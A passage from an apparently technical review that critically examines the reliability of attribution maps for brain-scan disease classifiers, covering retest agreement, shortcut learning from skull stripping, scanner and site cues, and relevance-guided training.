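The value in the first row is close to the best possible, but the two halves came from the same recording. One half contained the odd-numbered images and the other the even-numbered ones, with consecutive images usually taken a few seconds apart. The preprocessing had already removed fluctuations faster than one cycle in ten seconds, so consecutive images would have contained much the same signal. Comparing the first half of a session with the second half would have been a stricter test.

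For the second row, Bhat and colleagues used the 74 test participants who had repeat scans, giving 205 pairs of visits a median of 24.4 months apart. For the third row, they paired each person's first scan with another person's later scans and repeated this with 10,000 random pairings.

Most of the agreement in the second row, a correlation of 0.61, comes from a pattern that the whole group shares, because another person's scan already gives 0.46 (third row). The 0.61 therefore overstates how reliable the map is as a description of one person. If a patient's map ranks the limbic system first, many other people's maps probably do too, and the ranking may reflect the network more than the patient.

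Suppose that each map is the sum of three independent parts: a shared pattern, a lasting personal part and a part specific to the visit. The MMSE correlations then imply that about 46% of the variance is shared, 15% is personal and 39% is specific to the visit. With the shared pattern subtracted, the correlation between one person's maps from two visits would be $0.146/0.537 = 0.27$. Little of a map's deviation from the average would therefore reappear at the next visit, although rank correlations of seven items don't follow this model exactly.

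Part of the attribution is specific to the person. The average correlation between a person's own visits was more than six standard deviations above what different people produced, and none of the 10,000 random pairings reached it. This shows that the difference isn't zero, but not that it is large enough to be useful. For MMSE, a tenth of the participants had a correlation of about 0.34 or less between their own visits, which is below the average for different people.

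Some of the shared pattern may come from how Bhat and colleagues removed connections. They point out that a connection between two systems disappears when either system is removed, so the seven scores are not independent. Setting the removed connections to zero may also contribute. In a nearly linear network, this changes the output by $w_e x_e$, which includes a term $w_e \bar{x}_e$ that is the same for everyone, where $\bar{x}_e$ is the connection's average strength. The network also receives a flag for each connection showing whether the scan covered it. The program set those flags to zero too, which would have nearly the same effect on everyone. Replacing the connections with their average strength and leaving the flags unchanged would remove much of this shared component and make the personal component easier to see.

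The study has other limits. The predictions were weak, with an $R^2$ of 0.05 for MMSE and 0.09 for ADAS-Cog13, and a better network might respond more to individual differences. The visits were two years apart, which is long enough in a dementia study that some of the change between them may reflect real decline. The scans also came from many sites with different settings, which the researchers corrected for when comparing scans within sessions but not across visits. The results therefore don't give a general figure for how reliable personal maps are. A study with two scans a week apart would separate noise from decline.

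Attributions may be more reproducible for structural scans. In Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues' study, their similarity was 0.94 within patients and 0.80 between them, so most of the difference between people persisted from scan to scan. Anatomy changes slowly, and the patients' diagnoses were stable. The comparison between people is again essential, because a similarity of 0.80 would look like good reproducibility if one didn't know that the scans came from different patients.

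### Stable but wrong

Chen and colleagues show algebraically that reliability alone is not enough. Let $g$ be the correct map, $f$ the map from one sample and $\bar{f}$ the average map over all possible samples. The expected error is then

$$E\,\lVert g - f\rVert^2 = \lVert g - \bar{f}\rVert^2 + E\,\lVert f - \bar{f}\rVert^2 .$$

Repeating the analysis estimates only how much the attributions vary around their average. The average itself could be any distance from the truth. A program that ignored the network and always displayed the same picture of a brain would have no variation. The weight maps in Haufe and colleagues' simulation were wrong on average, because they consistently marked a corner that contained no signal.

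The formula assumes that there is one correct map. This makes sense for finding where the brain carries information about a disease, but not for finding what a network uses, because each retrained network has its own correct map. Maps from ten retrained networks may therefore disagree even though each is faithful to its own network, and a method that made them agree would hide real differences between the networks.

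Researchers can also make maps more stable without making them more accurate. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) examines SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the input. In theory and in experiments, more smoothing made the maps less sensitive to the choice of training data and the randomness of training, but moved them further from the original gradient. Maps further from the gradient can still be accurate, since SmoothGrad located Siegel and colleagues' target regions very well. But smoothing would have made the maps more stable even if SmoothGrad had located those regions badly.

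Repeating the analysis also does not reveal a shortcut present in all the data, because every retrained network can learn it, and their attribution maps may then agree closely.

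## Preprocessing experiments: accurate maps of a misleading cue

A map can describe the network correctly, reappear after retraining, and still mislead about the disease if the network relies on a shortcut. Suppose the scanner used for most patients makes brain tissue look slightly brighter than the one used for healthy volunteers. A network could then tell the groups apart by the brightness of the temporal lobes. A correct map would highlight those lobes, and a doctor expecting signs of Alzheimer's disease there would approve of it.

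Expert approval is therefore a weak safeguard. *Parkinson's Classification and the Hidden Traps of Multi-Site Data*, from the University of Michigan's MIDAS, describes a network that recognised Parkinson's disease with 80% accuracy. Clinicians approved its saliency maps before the problems with the data emerged.

Head motion could also become a shortcut if patients find it harder to lie still and their scans are more blurred. *Head Motion Degrades Machine Learning Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) reports that uncorrected motion in PET scans, which track a radioactive tracer, lowered accuracy by 10% with one tracer and 5% with another. This shows that motion affects a classifier's output, but not that a classifier has used it to recognise patients.

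The software that prepares the scans can leave traces too. Researchers can look for these by preparing the same scans in several ways and training a network on each version.

### Removing the skull and the grey levels

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*. They took 990 T1-weighted ADNI scans of 159 patients and 990 of 201 controls, matched the groups for age and sex, and registered every scan to a standard brain. They made two copies of each scan, one with the skull and one without. They also converted both copies to black and white at three thresholds, turning voxels above the threshold white and the rest black. The thresholds were percentages of the typical brightness of white matter.

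For each of the eight versions, they trained a small convolutional network up to 30 times, using ten splits of the data by person and three random starts. They computed maps with LRP's β rule (β = 0). The overlap columns show how closely each version's maps match those for ordinary skull-stripped scans. Overlap is the number of voxels in the top tenth of relevance in both maps, divided by the number in the top tenth of at least one.

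| Grey levels | Accuracy, skull kept | Accuracy, skull removed | Overlap, skull kept | Overlap, skull removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 71.1% | 81.6% | 0.01 | 1 (reference) |
| Black and white, 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Black and white, 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Black and white, 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% | 0.01 | 0.16 |

Removing the skull raised accuracy by ten percentage points, and then thresholding the scans to black and white lowered it by at most 3.5 points. At the lowest threshold, almost the whole brain turns white, leaving little more than its silhouette. The ventricles begin to matter at the middle threshold and the hippocampus at the highest.

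Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues infer that the networks rely mainly on the outline of the brain, which skull stripping turns into a sharp edge. Their evidence is that classification remained accurate without the grey levels, that relevance was concentrated at the tissue boundary, and that the silhouette networks' maps resembled those for ordinary stripped scans.

### How much of this depends on the maps

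The overlap of 0.01 is low partly because of the method. Under the β = 0 rule, a voxel's share of relevance is proportional to its value, so the voxels outside the brain, which stripping sets to zero, get none. If a network trained on unstripped scans puts its highest relevance in the scalp, its map can't overlap with that of a stripped scan, whatever the two networks do inside the brain. Comparing the maps only within the brain would be more informative.

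The comparison also lacks a baseline for retraining, so we don't know whether 0.17 is low or about what two networks trained on identical scans would reach.

Some of the other similarity measures are hard to trust. By structural similarity and earth mover's distance, the silhouette networks' maps came closest to the reference. But both measures also put the maps from unstripped scans at the lowest threshold (structural similarity 0.87, earth mover's distance 0.50) closer to the reference than the maps from stripped scans at the highest threshold (0.80 and 1.01). The unstripped maps shared almost none of their top voxels with the reference, so these measures seem to reflect something other than location. Ordinary correlation separates stripped scans (0.51 to 0.58) from unstripped scans (0.08 to 0.23) but barely distinguishes the three thresholds.

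The maps also come from the version of LRP that often marked places far from the target in Siegel and colleagues' tests. A method that tends to highlight sharp edges could mark the brain's surface even if the network relied little on it.

Several conclusions don't depend on the maps. In these scans, skull stripping made the diagnosis easier for this network to learn. Once the skull was removed, grey-level differences inside the brain added little. Networks given almost nothing but the silhouette of the stripped brain reached 78.1%, compared with 62.5% at the same threshold with the skull kept, so the silhouette carries a good deal of information about the diagnosis.

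The accuracies don't show that a network trained on ordinary skull-stripped scans uses the silhouette, because the silhouette networks were trained separately on different images. Retraining after removing voxels has the same problem. If the outline and the hippocampus carry overlapping information, a network could use the hippocampus when it is visible and the outline when it isn't, with similar accuracy. To test whether the network trained on grey-level scans uses the outline, researchers could change only the outline in its input scans, for example by trimming a thin layer from a control's brain.

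### Shrinkage or a trace of the software

Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's outline and volume could reflect the disease itself. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues note that registration doesn't fully correct for this shrinkage. The outline after registration may therefore reflect both lost tissue and how the software processed the scan.

One of their own results supports the anatomical reading. With the skull kept, the highest threshold raised accuracy from 71.1% to 78.0%. Dark fluid turns black at that threshold, which makes tissue boundaries stand out without skull stripping. So most of the benefit of stripping may come from making real anatomy easier to see.

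Whether to call this a shortcut depends partly on what the network is for. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues hoped the networks would detect finer changes in the tissue, and they describe volume as a well-established feature that stripping introduces artificially. A doctor who only wants to detect dementia may be content with a network that measures shrinkage, though a simpler measurement could do the same. The outline would be a shortcut in a stricter sense if the stripping software made different errors in patients than in controls for reasons unrelated to the disease.

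A test on scans from Graz, in Austria, gives some evidence of a software effect. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues applied the trained networks to 358 scans of dementia patients and 401 of controls, prepared with the same software. Accuracy on ordinary stripped scans fell from 81.6% in ADNI to 72.9% in Graz. Accuracy on unstripped scans was 72.3%, slightly higher than in ADNI, so the advantage of stripping almost disappeared. The volumes of the stripped brains also differed systematically between Graz and ADNI, although the unstripped images had similar distributions.

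Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues suggest that this shift in volume contributed to the loss of accuracy. It probably did, but the shift would also harm a network that measured real shrinkage. If the software cuts slightly closer to the brain in every Graz scan, healthy people would appear to have lost tissue, which would bias the network's measurement.

The shift in volume can't fully explain the poor accuracy either. At the middle threshold, accuracy in Graz was 52.2% with the skull removed and 51.9% with it kept, while calling everyone healthy would give 52.8%. The images with the skull kept had no such shift, so something else must have stopped those networks from working on the new scans. The contrast between tissues may have differed, so that a fixed threshold selected different tissue.

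### Training a network to keep relevance inside the brain

Three years earlier, the same group had tried to prevent networks from using the skull or the edge left by its removal. Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, computed an LRP map for every scan during training and rewarded the network for relevance inside the brain. If $R_i$ is the relevance of voxel $i$, and $M_i$ is 1 inside the brain and 0 outside, training minimises

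$$L = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat{y}_c \;-\; \sum_i M_i R_i .$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, where $y_c$ is the correct value for class $c$ and $\hat{y}_c$ is the predicted probability. Total relevance is fixed, so increasing it inside the brain reduces it outside. The network still receives the whole scan, including the skull.

The experiments used 264 scans of 128 patients and 378 scans of 290 controls, all from one scanner in Graz. The table gives balanced accuracy for each type of registration.

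| Registration | Skull kept | Skull removed | Skull kept, relevance guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% |
| Linear | 74.3% | 79.5% | 86.2% |
| Nonlinear | 77.6% | 82.1% | 83.5% |

Guidance raised accuracy by 6 to 12 points over ordinary training on the same unstripped scans, but by only 1 to 7 points over stripping. Accuracy typically varied by 3 to 6 points between the five parts of the data. The reported accuracies are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers had no separate test set and selected networks using the same held-out parts on which they measured accuracy. A logistic regression that used only the volumes of the brain, the grey matter and the ventricles reached 82.0%.

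Stripping helped here too, by 5 to 6 points. Since every scan came from the same machine, differences between scanners can't explain that benefit.

Without guidance, relevance in the maps was highest in the scalp and skull on unstripped scans, and at the surface of the brain on stripped ones. With guidance, it moved to deep tissue beside the ventricles. Tinauer, Heber and colleagues conclude that the guided networks rely on fewer, more relevant and more plausible voxels.

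Guidance must have changed the networks themselves, because a change in the display alone could not affect accuracy. But a network can earn the full reward and still use the skull. Suppose a unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_b - x_s)$ from a brain voxel $x_b$ and a skull voxel $x_s$. Let $x_b$ be 1 in everyone, and let $x_s$ be 0.2 in patients and 0.9 in controls. The output is 0.8 for patients and 0.1 for controls, and the whole difference comes from the skull. Because the β = 0 rule ignores negative contributions, it assigns all the relevance to the brain voxel. The map would lie entirely inside the brain, and the reward would be at its maximum.

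Nothing indicates that the guided networks learned this, but their LRP maps can't rule it out, because training optimised those maps. A better check would be to replace each person's skull and scalp with someone else's and see whether the prediction changes. Maps from an unrelated method, such as occlusion, would also help.

The higher accuracy doesn't settle the question either, because an additional training objective can reduce overfitting in a small dataset regardless of what it rewards. Rewarding relevance in an arbitrary region the same size as the brain would show how much of the gain comes from directing the network to the brain itself.

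The move towards the ventricles may also have a technical cause. Training rewarded relevance anywhere in the brain. But LRP spreads relevance over all the voxels that a kernel covers, and near the brain's surface some of those lie outside the brain, where relevance earns no reward. Features deep inside the brain avoid this loss, so training may favour them even if the surface is just as informative about the disease.

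### Unstripped scans with saliency inside the brain

Martin and colleagues' dementia networks, whose maps mostly agreed with known anatomy, also received scans that included the skull, but without any guidance. Martin and colleagues found that the most salient pixels lay mainly inside the brain, except in the average Grad-CAM map and some of the LIME and occlusion maps. They attribute these exceptions to enlarging a coarse map, the choice of layer, and noise, and conclude that the networks had learned to ignore the background.

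This differs from the scalp relevance found in Graz, but both findings could be correct for their own networks. Martin and colleagues had scans of many more people and randomly varied the contrast, noise and size of the training images, which makes cues based on those properties less reliable. The brain also fills much of a slice through the middle of the head, so a fair comparison needs to allow for the share of the image it covers. Blanking everything outside the brain, as Asare did with tumour images, would test the conclusion without relying on a map.

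Their six single-slice networks averaged 72.4% balanced accuracy on held-out people from the original collection and 73.7% on 130 people from another collection, ADNI. This is evidence that the networks did not rely on a shortcut found only in the original data, but they could still have relied on one common to both collections. Saliency inside the brain is weaker evidence against a shortcut, because the brain tissue itself can reveal which scanner produced the image.

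### Scanner and site

Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, measured how easily a classifier can tell which site a scan came from. The main test used structural scans of 546 people from six sites in an autism collection. Rahbar passed the scans through large networks pretrained by other researchers, without changing their weights, and trained a simple classifier on the output to identify the site. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.95 and 0.93 with two pretrained networks and 0.96 with a network that had random weights.

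A simple classifier could identify the site without a neural network. Even after Rahbar shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels, it scored 0.95 for site, compared with 0.33 for sex. Adjusting the networks' output for age, sex and diagnosis hardly affected the result, so recorded differences between the people at each site don't explain it. However, the scans had little preprocessing and kept the skull, so head position may have helped. With functional connectivity, which contains no image of the head, the score for site was lower but still 0.81, compared with 0.29 for autism.

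More preprocessing doesn't necessarily remove scanner differences. *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data* (2019) reports that they remained after careful preparation, even in maps of tissue type. Warping the brains more closely to a standard shape made the differences stronger, possibly because of interpolation.

A cue that remains after the image is shrunk to 1,728 voxels is probably spread over much of the image. Each voxel may contribute very little, so a map that shows only the highest scores could miss the cue. *Mask of Truth*, a study of chest X-rays, raises a similar concern that SHAP, which explains one image at a time, may not reveal noise that a scanner adds to every image.

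Knowing the site where a scan was made helps a disease classifier only if the proportion of patients differs between sites, as it does in ADNI. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues list the 3,269 scans from which they selected their 1,980. One site contributed 40 scans of patients and none of controls, and another contributed 80 of controls and none of patients. Guessing each site's more likely diagnosis, after adjusting for the larger number of control scans, would be correct for 70% of the patients' scans and 70% of the controls'. Their network's accuracy on unstripped scans was 71.1%.

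The 70% overstates the accuracy a network could gain from the rule on new people, because the rule was derived from and scored on the same scans, and many people had several scans. Matching for age and sex also changed the proportions somewhat. The unstripped network kept its accuracy in Graz, where information about ADNI's sites is useless, so it probably didn't depend much on that information. Still, the calculation takes minutes and gives a higher baseline than 50%.

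A network may be able to recognise the site without using it to diagnose. In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested for use by removing information about the site and measuring how well the disease classifier then performed. Performance fell to 0.65, and they attribute a 9% improvement to the site shortcut. Removing information about sex changed the result by 0.004. This kind of intervention tests reliance more directly than a map does, provided it removes the site information without also removing signs of the disease, which may be difficult. When Rahbar removed the site information from every stage of a network that outlines brain structures, the overlap with the reference outlines fell from 0.84 to 0.18. Removing the same amount of randomly chosen information left it at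 0.83.

Maps may be more useful for finding shortcuts when researchers compare them between networks. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* ranks brain regions by their average attribution in a disease classifier and compares the ranking with that of a network trained to recognise sex. Sex is a good test case because networks can recognise it from a brain scan while clinicians generally can't, so nobody would spot the cue by looking at a single map. A third network, trained to recognise the disease from data balanced for sex, shows how similar the rankings would be without the shortcut. In ADNI scans and two other image collections, the similarity measures varied with how strongly sex and the label were associated in the training data.

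A similar ranking is still only indirect evidence. Two networks can use different features of the same region. The hippocampus, for example, might differ in one way between the sexes and in another between patients and controls. The comparison is also only as reliable as the attribution maps it uses.
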